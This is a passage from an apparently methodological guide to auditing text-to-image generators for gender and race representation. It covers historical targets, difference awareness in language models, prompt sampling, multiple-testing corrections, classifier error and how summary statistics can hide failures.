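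The source of the target matters too. The DoFaiR benchmark, from *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), uses fact-checked labels. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a Google image search to set the target for a prompt about programmers in a historical setting where all of them were women. A method designed to balance the genders produced an even split on this prompt, so it did well against an equal-gender target but badly against the women-only one. An image search shows which pictures are popular or available online, so an auditor should check a target based on one against a historical source.

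*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) presents DivBench, a benchmark that measures both too little diversity and too much. This requires sorting the prompts beforehand.

When a prompt names an individual, the auditor checks whether each picture shows that person. Age, clothing and setting can vary unless the prompt specifies them, but there is no reason to vary the person's race or gender.

Instructions to avoid stereotypes can distort answers even here. In January 2025, Wang, Phan and colleagues asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes (*Fairness through Difference Awareness*, 2025). It first suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor. This was a single exchange, and casting allows more latitude than a portrait does, but the suggestion was strange for the role of a specific Chinese man.

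If the user states the attribute, the target is what they stated, as in Raghavan's example of a white veterinarian with a dog. The request should normally take priority over the historical record too. Someone who asks for "a female pope" has asked for an invented scene, so a picture of a man would be a failure even though every real pope has been a man. An auditor who sorted prompts only by historical group would mark the requested picture as wrong.

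### Estimating historical targets with a language model

The statistics needed to set a target don't exist for much of the past. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) therefore used a language model to estimate them. Its prompts combined 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, with ten periods: the 17th to 21st centuries and five decades of the 20th. Each prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]".

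Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each generated ten pictures for every combination of activity and period, 30,000 in all. FairFace classified the gender and race of the people in them. The researchers compared these results with a plausible mixture of gender and race that OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated for each activity and period. They measured excess and shortfall separately for each prompt before averaging by category, so that opposite errors wouldn't cancel.

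FLUX.1 drew too many men in the cooking category, where GPT-4o predicted mostly women for periods before the 20th century. It drew too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education, where GPT-4o predicted mostly men. The paper describes a general tendency for FLUX.1 to draw too many men, but its breakdown by category shows a larger excess of women than of men in 16 of 20 categories, so the category results are a better guide.

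To test GPT-4o's estimates, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared them with historical figures from Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics. The average error was 4.64 percentage points. This is also a pooled figure, and it covers very different results:

| Part of the check | GPT-4o's average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Share of women or men | 1.90 |
| Share from Europe, all periods | 8.75 |
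| Share from Europe, 19th century | 17.13 |
| Average over both genders and six continents | 4.64 |

The check covered only three of the 20 categories (education, agriculture and work) and only from the 19th century onwards, so it can't confirm the finding about education in the 17th and 18th centuries. Our World in Data has no figures by race, so the check compared continents instead, and the racial targets remain untested.

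A second language model, Llama 3.2, produced similar results for FLUX.1, but the targets could still be wrong, because two models trained on much of the same text may well make the same mistakes. Llama's estimate of Europe's share in the 19th century was off by even more, 27.63 points.

GPT-4o also had instructions to think globally and avoid focusing on one region. This is reasonable for "a person farming in the 17th century", which names no country, and means the target covers farmers in China and India as well as Europe. FLUX.1 exceeded the estimated share of white people in agriculture by 58 percentage points. But a global estimate would be useless for "a surgeon in 1950s Britain".

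De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe the estimates as starting points for finding major divergences, not as substitutes for historical records or expert judgement, and they don't claim to prescribe a correct way of depicting the past. On this basis, a 40-point gap in a category is worth investigating, while a gap of five points could easily come from an error in the target.

### Difference awareness in language models

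Another reason for caution is that language models are often poor at recognising real differences between groups, an ability Wang and colleagues call difference awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward treating every group the same. A model can do well on those benchmarks and still fail to recognise, for instance, that the US military draft applies to men but not women.

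Descriptive questions concern facts, while normative questions depend on values. Correlation tests, a third category, leave open whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. One such test compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". An open image prompt has the same ambiguity, so the auditor's choice of target is a value judgement even when the numbers come from a census.

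Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The four descriptive ones cover the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, US law on discrimination, and grounds for asylum. The four normative ones cover harmful assumptions (adapted from BBQ), offensive statements, affirmative action at work, and cultural appropriation. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them the same.

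Two scores summarise the answers:

- DiffAware is the share of questions about real differences for which the model picks the correct group.
- CtxtAware takes those correct answers, adds the cases where the model distinguished between groups that it should have treated alike, and gives the share of this total that was correct.

Random guessing scores one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is a real difference, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. It is useful to combine the two scores because identifying real differences is of little use if the model also reports differences that don't exist.

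The researchers tested ten models. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the existing fairness tests, where 1 is perfect, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware, but not on DiffAware.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models common debiasing instructions, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." DiffAware fell in nearly every case. It fell much more on normative questions, where people may disagree about the right answer, but it also fell on factual ones. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation could switch to saying neither gender was. Asylum was the exception, possibly because the instructions made models more willing to select one group than to deny asylum to both.

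Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also started distinguishing between groups they should have treated the same. A single instruction for all prompts seems unlikely to work in either direction.

Newer results on normative questions are similar. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), debiasing prompts lowered DiffAware for eight of ten models on the questions adapted from BBQ. GPT-5.6's score fell from 17.2% to 0.8%. These questions ask which of two assumptions would be more harmful, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would get facts wrong.

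The scores are sensitive to the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tried 22 prompt combinations on Gemma 2 9B, and the model's DiffAware score for affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. On the four descriptive benchmarks, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.12 to 0.57. Some of the effect of a debiasing instruction could therefore come from the change in wording. But a consistent drop across several instructions, models and benchmarks is harder to explain that way.

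Wang and colleagues also combine questions about race, gender and other attributes in each score, so a middling result could hide good performance on one attribute and poor performance on another. They recommend against averaging across the eight benchmarks, which involve different contexts and values.

An auditor who uses a language model to estimate targets should ask for the facts without a debiasing instruction and check a sample of the answers. GPT-4o, which supplied the targets in *Synthetic History*, was one of the models that struggled with difference awareness.

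### Fidelity to the record and wider representation

People would disagree about whether to use historical statistics even if the statistics were perfect. The case for using them is strongest when someone wants to learn about the past. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić warn that inaccurate pictures can distort public understanding of history, and a viewer who doesn't already know the facts can't notice the error.

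Supporters of diversity measures can make this argument too. A picture of women in the US Senate of the 1800s hides the fact that no women served there. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that colour-blindness obscures historical discrimination and makes it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences.

The first argument for wider representation is that image generators leave some people out. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), Stable Diffusion users said they felt underrepresented, dissatisfied and angry at how it depicted their identities. Mitchell warns that showing too many white people in neutral or positive situations would reinforce a white-dominant view of the world. If generated pictures of the past have the same effect, matching the historical record could teach viewers that certain people don't belong in certain roles. Many of these pictures also illustrate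 stories or games, where accuracy may matter less than who is included.

Representation and accuracy conflict less often than the Gemini incident suggests. In *Synthetic History*, Stable Diffusion XL produced about 930 men and 70 women for the 17th century, although the prompted activities included cooking and family life. Women were roughly half of the population then, so adding more of them to those scenes would make the pictures more representative and more accurate.

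The real conflict between historical accuracy and diversity arises with groups that excluded people, such as the 19th-century Senate. For these prompts, the historical record seems the better default, because users who want an alternative history can ask for one, while users who want the real history may not realise they have received something else. Someone could reasonably reject this argument if they think the main harm comes from repeatedly seeing the same kinds of people in powerful roles, since most users will never change the default.

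*Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) offers some evidence about what users accept. Its participants made collages with different image tools and explained their choices. They cited diversity as a reason for adding an image 48% of the time with a tool that showed pictures alongside real political debates about the subject, but 28% with one that diversified pictures as Gemini had. They tended to reject the Gemini-style pictures as unfactual and inauthentic. So people may welcome a wider range of faces when they can see the reason for it, although making a collage is quite different from requesting a single picture.

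De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that neither strict fidelity nor unrestricted diversity is enough, and OpenAI has said there is no single correct balance. For disputed prompts, an auditor can publish the result under more than one target, as in the surgeon example, and state where each target came from.

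## Choosing prompts and drawing enough samples

After setting the targets, an auditor has to choose which prompts to run and how many pictures to generate for each. Generating more pictures won't reveal a failure on a prompt that was left out, and a prompt with too few pictures can look fine by chance.

### Traffic weights, equal weights and oversampling

One option is to match the prompt frequencies in the developer's logs, so that a prompt making up 1% of requests also makes up 1% of the test. A statistic weighted this way estimates what users get on average, but rare contexts barely affect it. If one request in 10,000 concerns a particular historical group, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none about that group.

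With equal weights, every context on the auditor's list gets the same number of pictures, so none goes untested. But the average depends on how the auditor wrote the list. Replacing "a doctor" with "a surgeon", "a GP" and "a paediatrician" triples the influence of medicine, although the model is the same.

The auditor can also test rare fixed prompts far more often than users request them, then weight the results by traffic to get an overall figure. Suppose fixed prompts make up 1% of traffic and the auditor can sample 2,000 pictures. The margins below are 95% margins of error for shares near 50%, where the margin is widest.

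| Allocation | Ordinary pictures | Fixed-prompt pictures | Margin, overall | Margin, fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 1,980 | 20 | ±2.2 points | ±22 points |
| Half and half, then reweighted | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |

Oversampling makes the overall figure about one point less precise and the figure for fixed prompts 19 points more precise, which is worthwhile for anyone looking for failures. But reweighting the overall figure brings back dilution, so the auditor still has to report the fixed prompts separately.

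Outside auditors rarely have traffic data. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy constraints limit access to large collections of real user prompts. Public collections are a partial substitute. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) took some of its test prompts from DiffusionDB, which holds 2.3 million distinct prompts that people wrote for image generators. A list of distinct prompts shows what people ask for, but not how often.

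### Different wordings of the same request

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much an audit's results depend on its wording. They presented 200 statements about social stereotypes to eight language models and recorded how often each model's answer favoured the stereotype. The templates around the statements varied the task, the model's role, the tone and whose opinion the statement was. They used the average over 360 templates as the reference, then simulated 10,000 smaller audits of each type, with 200 responses per model.

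| Audit design | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 200 random pairs of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, 11 or 12 statements each | 1.75 | 5.5% |

A random spread of templates did almost as well as a carefully balanced one, so most of the benefit came from using many templates. The error fell steadily as the audit covered more conditions, reaching 6.28 points with four and 3.80 with nine.

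Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Asking a model in five equivalent ways whether it agreed with a statement changed its answer at least once in 17.1% of cases. Some of that was randomness, since asking the same question three times changed the answer in 6.3% of cases. Using three different wordings changed it in 10.5%.

These numbers come from text models and use the benchmark's own average as the reference. Gan and colleagues weighted the conditions equally for coverage and don't claim that the weights match real use. The average also pools the conditions, and 11 or 12 responses per condition would leave a margin of error of nearly 30 points on any single one. An audit of individual contexts therefore needs many wordings and many responses in each.

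Balestri's audit collected 1,600 pictures from GPT Image 1.5 using only four phrases for a person. Treating those pictures as one random sample gives the pooled share of women a standard error of 1.1 points. But if the four phrases stand in for all the ways of asking for a picture of a person, there are only four observations, with shares of women ranging from 0.8% to 72.5%. The standard error is then 16 points, and generating more pictures for the same phrases would hardly reduce it.

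Language models can easily supply extra wordings, but their paraphrases need checking. Chataigner and colleagues asked two models for five kinds of paraphrase, such as a more formal version or one in African American English. They had people judge 4,452 of the paraphrases and built automatic filters to do the same job. Among paraphrases that passed the filters, 93% of the formal ones met the human judges' standard, but only 43% of those meant to switch between active and passive voice did.

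For images, a paraphrase can also change the target. For example, rewording "a surgeon in 1950s Britain" as "a British surgeon" omits the date. The auditor should check that every wording in a context has the same target.

### Fairness gerrymandering

An audit that checks only broad contexts can miss failures in their combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with groups of people. Half of a population is black and half white, and half of each group are men. A program accepts all the black men and white women, and rejects all the black women and white men. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people, so it looks fair when race and gender are checked separately.

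The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose the target is half women for every prompt, and a generator produces these shares of women:

| | "young" | "old" | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| "a nurse" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who reports results by job and by age will find no error, because each job and each age has one all-female prompt and one all-male prompt, which cancel out when pooled.

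Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often meet the requirement for each broad group but substantially violate it for combinations of groups.

Testing every combination quickly requires too many pictures to be practical. Fifty occupations, 20 countries and ten periods make 10,000 contexts, and 100 pictures of each would make a million. Adding five settings, such as a street or an office, would raise that to five million.

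A smaller sample would have one picture for each of the 10,000 combinations. This would give 50 pictures for each pairing of country and period, enough to reveal a large problem with, say, 18th-century Japan. But it could easily miss a skew that affects only 18th-century Japanese doctors.

It also makes sense to check only some groups. Any imperfect system performs terribly on the set of cases it got wrong, so Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define. They prove that searching for a badly treated group is equivalent to searching for a rule that predicts the system's decisions somewhat better than chance, a known problem in machine learning. No efficient method is likely to solve this problem in every case, but ordinary learning programs often work well in practice.

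An image auditor can apply the idea by tagging every prompt with its country, period and occupation, then training a small model to predict from the tags which pictures will be wrong. If the predictions are better than chance, the tags that drive them point to a failing combination. The audit can still miss very small groups, because the definition Kearns and colleagues use multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population.

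### Finding contexts that nobody listed

Several tools use language models to suggest problems that an auditor hasn't thought of. *OpenBias* (2024) uses a language model to suggest which attributes might be skewed in pictures generated from a set of captions. It then generates the pictures and uses a second model to answer questions about what they show. It can score each caption separately or average the scores over captions. It can find unexpected attributes, but only for the captions it started with.

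TIBET works on one prompt at a time, because Chinchure and colleagues worried that averaging across prompts could mask biases. GPT-3 lists attributes that might matter for the prompt, then writes an alternative prompt for each value of each attribute. For "a computer programmer", the alternatives might specify a man or a woman. The image generator produces 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each alternative. The original prompt gets a high bias score if its pictures resemble those for the male version much more than those for the female one, and a low score if they resemble both equally.

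Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, automate the search for the prompts themselves. Their program repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes 15 short prompts.
2. The image generator produces 15 pictures for each, and the language model writes 15 more specific versions of each prompt, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor".
3. The program scores how well the pictures and the specific versions match, and keeps the five prompts with the worst match.
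4. The language model writes two variations on each of those five, such as "a dentist" for "a doctor", and adds five new random prompts.

The search found, for example, a prompt for which the image model FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists. Most of its discoveries did not involve people, and the most common kind concerned the setting, such as a dog that always appeared on grass. When people compared pictures from these prompts with pictures from random ones, they usually judged the discovered prompts more biased.

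The tools don't find the same things. When Cohen and colleagues gave OpenBias a prompt about a person holding a hot dog, it generated questions about the person's gender and age, although no person was visible in the pictures. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its own method correctly identified 91.6% of biases, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. That test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias wasn't built to detect, so the gap may be smaller on gender or race.

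All these tools mainly detect too little variety, which makes them poorly suited to the errors Gemini made. TIBET could penalise a model for correctly drawing only men as the Founding Fathers, as could a target of half women for every prompt. MineTheGap also penalises pictures that match none of the specific versions, so it could in principle flag a female Founding Father. Its search method works with any score, and an auditor could replace the bias score with the share of pictures that contradict the historical record.

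Testing a long list of names is a more direct way to find fixed prompts. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, compiled 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the countries of the world, and inserted their names into about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the answer regardless of the name, so any change in a model's answer was an error. With 16 language models, three languages and four prompt formats, this produced 1.9 billion data points. They repeated the test with real texts, such as news articles and tweets. For one version of Llama 3, bias scores from the real and artificial sentences had correlations between 0.88 and 0.98.

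For pictures, the list could contain rulers, parliaments, armies and sports teams, with their dates. The auditor would need a separate target for each name, because changing the name should change the picture. Lists also have gaps. Elbouanani and colleagues chose politicians who appeared often in the news, so their results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

Red-teamers and users find contexts that no list includes, such as asking Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. But people post surprising pictures and ignore ordinary ones, so their reports can't show how often a failure occurs. The auditor should add the reported prompt to the test set, along with similar ones such as soldiers from other armies of the period, and measure the failure rate on new pictures.

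### How many pictures each context needs

For an open prompt, the 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n pictures is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With fixed prompts, the question is how high the failure rate could be when the auditor has seen no failures. If the true rate is f, the chance that n pictures are all correct is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures.

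| Pictures per context | Margin for a 50% share | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures. An auditor who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% therefore needs about 300 pictures without an error.

By this standard, many published samples are small for judging single prompts. TIBET's 48 pictures give a margin of 14 points, and MineTheGap's 15 give about 25. *Synthetic History* used ten per prompt, for a margin of about 31 points, which is one reason to trust its category averages more than its results for any single activity and period. Small samples are enough to spot a prompt that always produces the same kind of person, but not to distinguish a share of 40% from one of 50%.

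### False alarms across many contexts

Auditors often test whether chance could explain a context's distance from its target. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far away if the context is on target, and a common rule is to flag any context with a p-value below 5%. An auditor who applies this rule to 200 contexts that are all on target will still flag about ten of them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 contexts, the auditor flags only those with a p-value below 0.025%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also causes the auditor to miss more real failures. The table gives the chance of detecting the problem in a context where 30% of the pictures show women and the target is 50%.

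| Pictures per context | Ordinary 5% test | Bonferroni correction for 200 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% |

False-discovery control is a compromise. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged contexts, for example to 10%. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its own limit. The limit is the rank times 10%, divided by the number of tests. With 200 contexts, the top of the list might look like this:

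| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 |

The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags every context up to it. If all the p-values after the sixth also exceed their limits, the auditor flags the first five contexts, including the third, whose p-value is slightly over its limit. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would flag only the first. The 10% guarantee is an average over many audits, and it requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways.

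If more pictures can be generated easily, the auditor can test in two rounds. Screening 200 contexts with 50 pictures each takes 10,000 pictures. If 20 contexts look suspicious, generating another 400 pictures for each brings the total to 18,000, compared with 80,000 for generating 400 for every context. The second round should use only new pictures, because some of the contexts that looked worst in the first round did so by chance. Prompts from MineTheGap should also be tested on new pictures, since the program selects them for their extreme scores.

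### Baselines and lost detail

A statistically significant result can still be attributed to the wrong cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) examined the practice of changing one detail in a prompt and attributing any change in the answer to that detail. On medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore be a general sensitivity to wording.

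They also repeated an older study of whether GPT-2 Large recommended pain treatment differently for different groups of patients. Of 28 comparisons between groups, 13 were significant at the 5% level, and five remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Four of those five had a matching paraphrase effect that was also significant after correction. An image auditor can make the same check by measuring how much the share of women varies between harmless rewordings before attributing a difference to the word that changed.

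The choice of measure matters as well. Yang and colleagues took biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender of the person, and asked two Qwen models to name the profession. They compared the effect of each swap with that of a paraphrase. On a test split of 1,724 biographies, the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, were:

| Measure | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Whether the answer changed | 0.093 |
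| Mutual information | How closely answers before and after the change agree | 0.078 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities for each answer | 0.00002 |
| KL divergence | Probabilities for each answer | 0.0001 |

Yang and colleagues classify the first two as aggregate measures and the last two as per-sample measures. The aggregate measures were not significant on this split, although both were significant on a larger set of 4,472 biographies. The mutual information here is between pairs of answers, so it is not the mutual information that measures differences between contexts.

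The aggregate measures can miss a change because they first reduce each response to a single answer. If the probability of "professor" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "professor", so the flip rate stays the same. Yang and colleagues explain that averaging isn't the cause, since the per-sample measures are averages over the biographies too.

The hidden effect was also small. The gender swap raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence by only 0.004 more than paraphrasing did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures like this also require the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. An image auditor usually has only finished pictures, but can still preserve detail, for example by recording all ten Monk skin tones instead of just "light" and "dark".

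### Partial pooling

With 20 pictures per context, many of the highest failure rates will be bad luck. If every one of 200 contexts has a true failure rate of 2%, about 12 of them will still show at least two wrong pictures in 20, a rate of 10% or more. Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each context's result towards the average, and it moves contexts with few pictures the most. One simple version is

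adjusted failure rate = (k + m × r)/(n + m)

where k is the number of wrong pictures out of n, r is the average failure rate across contexts, and m sets the strength of the pull. The auditor estimates m from how much the contexts differ from one another. The more alike they are, the larger m is.

Suppose r is 2% and m is 100. A context with two wrong pictures in 20 gets an adjusted rate of 3.3%, which is a sensible estimate if it is probably an ordinary context that was unlucky. But suppose another context really is broken and gets 60% of its pictures wrong:

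| Pictures | Wrong pictures | Raw failure rate | Adjusted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 31% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 48.4% |

With 20 pictures, the adjustment hides most of the failure. An ordinary context with a 2% failure rate would produce 12 wrong pictures in 20 less than once in a trillion tries, so luck is an implausible explanation. The formula estimates badly here because it assumes that all the contexts belong to one family and differ only moderately, which may well not be true of the failure an auditor is looking for.

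Partial pooling is still useful for ranking many similar open prompts. To keep it from hiding outliers, the auditor can pool fixed prompts only with other fixed prompts and print the raw counts next to the adjusted rates. If a context has an extreme raw count, the auditor should generate more pictures for it before making any adjustment, particularly if the audit will report its worst contexts.

### Classifier error that varies by context

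The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In a large audit, the labels usually come from software, whose accuracy can depend on the style of the picture. A program trained mostly on modern photographs may do badly on period paintings, where men wear wigs, lace and long hair. A prompt can change the style even if it doesn't mention a date. Cohen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew most of its nurses in black and white, while FLUX.1 Schnell often drew them in masks, which hide part of the face from a classifier.

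If the software mistakes some men for women and some women for men, then

reported share of women = true share × (1 − w) + (1 − true share) × v

where w is the share of women it labels as men and v is the share of men it labels as women. Suppose that v is 2% for photographs but 20% for period paintings (both figures are invented). A model that correctly draws only men for "the Founding Fathers" in the style of a painting will appear to get 20% of its pictures wrong. With 10,000 pictures the auditor will measure that false 20% very precisely.

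Pooling can also hide a classifier's high error on one kind of picture, such as paintings. If paintings make up 1% of the test, the software's average error on men will be about 2.2%, and its overall accuracy will look excellent. A classifier's published accuracy is therefore of little use unless it covers the kind of picture being classified.

The auditor can estimate v and w by labelling a sample of paintings by hand, then solve the equation for the true share:

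true share = (reported share − v)/(1 − v − w)

If the reported share is 26%, v is 20% and w is 10%, the true share is about 9%. But an estimate of v from 100 hand-labelled men has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and if v were 26%, the true share would be zero. For fixed prompts, it is usually better for a person to check every picture the software marks as wrong, and a random sample of those it marks as right to catch errors it missed.

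Some pictures get no label because the software can't find a face. Like refusals, these pictures drop out of the count unless the auditor records them. They may be more common in some contexts than in others because of masks, profiles and loose brushwork.

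## Summarising many prompts without hiding the failures

An audit of 1,000 contexts produces 1,000 rows of results, and few people will read them all. The auditor needs a summary to compare two versions of a model or decide where to look first. The choice of summary matters because each one leaves something out.

The table below gives invented results for ten prompts. The eight open prompts should produce half women, and each makes up 12% of requests. The two fixed prompts should produce only men, and each makes up 2% of requests.

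| Context | Target for women | Women in pictures | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "a lawyer" | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| "a chef" | 50% | 47% | −3 |
| "a journalist" | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| "a teacher" | 50% | 74% | +24 |
| "a nurse" | 50% | 86% | +36 |
| "a CEO" | 50% | 28% | −22 |
| "an engineer" | 50% | 12% | −38 |
| "the Founding Fathers" | 0% | 50% | +50 |
| "George Washington" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

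This model has two problems. It is badly skewed on four jobs, but the errors cancel in the pooled share. It also gets half its pictures of the Founding Fathers wrong, but that prompt is too rare to change the pooled share much. The next table shows seven summaries recalculated after fixing each problem separately. In the last column, the model is unchanged, but the auditor has wrongly set a target of half women for every prompt.

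| Summary | Model as it is | Four jobs fixed | Founding Fathers fixed | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled share of women | 49% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| Mean signed error (points) | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 16.6 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Contexts more than 10 points off | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst context (points off) | 50 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
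| 90th percentile of absolute error (points) | 38 | 5 | 36 | 38 |
| Average per-context entropy (bits) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The pooled share, the two mean errors and the entropy weight each context by its share of requests. The other three summaries count every context once. Nine of the ten contexts have an error at or below the 90th percentile. Because higher errors are worse, this percentile plays the same role as a low percentile of a score where higher is better.

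The pooled share and the mean signed error don't reveal either problem. Fixing the four jobs changes neither statistic, and fixing the Founding Fathers moves each by one point. The mean signed error is the pooled share minus the pooled target of 48%. It can show that a model leans the same way on most prompts, but a value near zero doesn't mean the errors on individual prompts are small.

Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the mean absolute error, which falls from 16.6 points to 2.2 when the four jobs are right. Errors can still be diluted, however, and the Founding Fathers contribute only one point. With equal weights they would contribute five points out of 18, but in an audit of 1,000 contexts they would contribute a twentieth of a point. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the errors, which *Synthetic History* kept by scoring excess and shortfall separately.

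The number of contexts outside a tolerance reflects both problems, but a miss of 11 points counts the same as a miss of 50. One failure among 1,000 contexts also barely changes the percentage.

Reporting the score for the worst context reveals the failure on the Founding Fathers prompt however rare that prompt is, provided the auditor tested it. But the score stays at 50 points even after all four jobs are fixed, so it doesn't measure progress on any other prompt. A percentile drops sharply when the jobs are fixed but hardly moves when the Founding Fathers prompt is. With 1,000 contexts, a model could get every picture wrong in 100 of them without affecting the 90th percentile.

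Average entropy avoids cancellation because it measures the spread within each context before averaging. But it ignores the target, so it falls when the outputs for the Founding Fathers are corrected. An auditor who treats higher values as better would conclude that the model had got worse.

None of the seven summaries reveals that the target is wrong. With a target of half women everywhere, the Founding Fathers look perfect and George Washington becomes the worst context, yet the mean absolute error, the number of failing contexts, the worst error and the percentile are the same as with the correct targets. The name of the worst context is more useful here than its score, because anyone who sees "George Washington, 0% women" at the top of a list of failures will realise that the target is wrong.

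### Sampling noise in the summaries

The percentages in the example are exact, but a real audit estimates them from a limited number of pictures, and some summaries then exaggerate the problem on average. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that small samples inflate several common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. These measures include the mean absolute deviation and the largest deviation from the average.

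The same thing happens to errors measured from a target. If the target is 50% women and the model's true share matches it, some samples will still contain too many women and others too few. The signed errors average out to zero, but absolute errors can't cancel because they are never negative. The mean absolute error is therefore about 9 points with 20 pictures per context, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400, even though the model is perfect.

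The result for the worst context is even more sensitive to noise. If 200 contexts are tested with 100 pictures each and all are on target, there is still about an even chance that the worst will look at least 15 points off. The expected worst result gets worse as contexts are added, so audits with different numbers of contexts aren't comparable on this measure. Setting a tolerance also produces false failures. With a tolerance of 10 points, an on-target context has a 26% chance of failing when tested with 20 pictures and a 3.5% chance with 100.

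Lum and colleagues recommend summarising the differences by their variance, because its inflation has a simple formula:

expected variance in the results = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

An auditor can therefore estimate the second term and subtract it. The same correction works for the average squared distance from a target. Suppose 200 open prompts with 20 pictures each have an average squared distance of 0.0225, or a typical distance of 15 percentage points. For shares near 50%, the sampling variance is 0.25/20, or 0.0125. Subtracting it leaves 0.01, or a typical distance of 10 percentage points.

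The corrected variance can come out negative by chance. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) follows the convention of replacing negative values with zero, although the estimate is unbiased only without this cut-off. It also warns against using uncorrected summaries to compare different ways of grouping the data. For example, if an auditor splits "a doctor" into three specialties and divides the same pictures among them, the noise in each row increases even though the model hasn't changed.

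Bootstrapping, a common way to get a margin of error, doesn't solve this. It resamples the existing data, which adds a second source of noise, so the range can miss the true value far too often. Lum and colleagues developed a "double-corrected" estimate that removes both. On a standard income dataset, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

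Leaving out every context with few pictures would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise the people in them. In an image audit, leaving out these contexts could remove the rare historical prompts that the auditor most needs to check. Generating more pictures for those prompts is better.

### Separate figures for open and fixed prompts

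An auditor should report open and fixed prompts separately. For the ten contexts above, the report could look like this:

| | Open prompts | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 16.3 points from target | 25% of pictures wrong |
| Contexts that fail | 4 of 8 more than 10 points off | 1 of 2 with any wrong picture |
| Worst context | "an engineer": 12% women, target 50% | "the Founding Fathers": 50% wrong |

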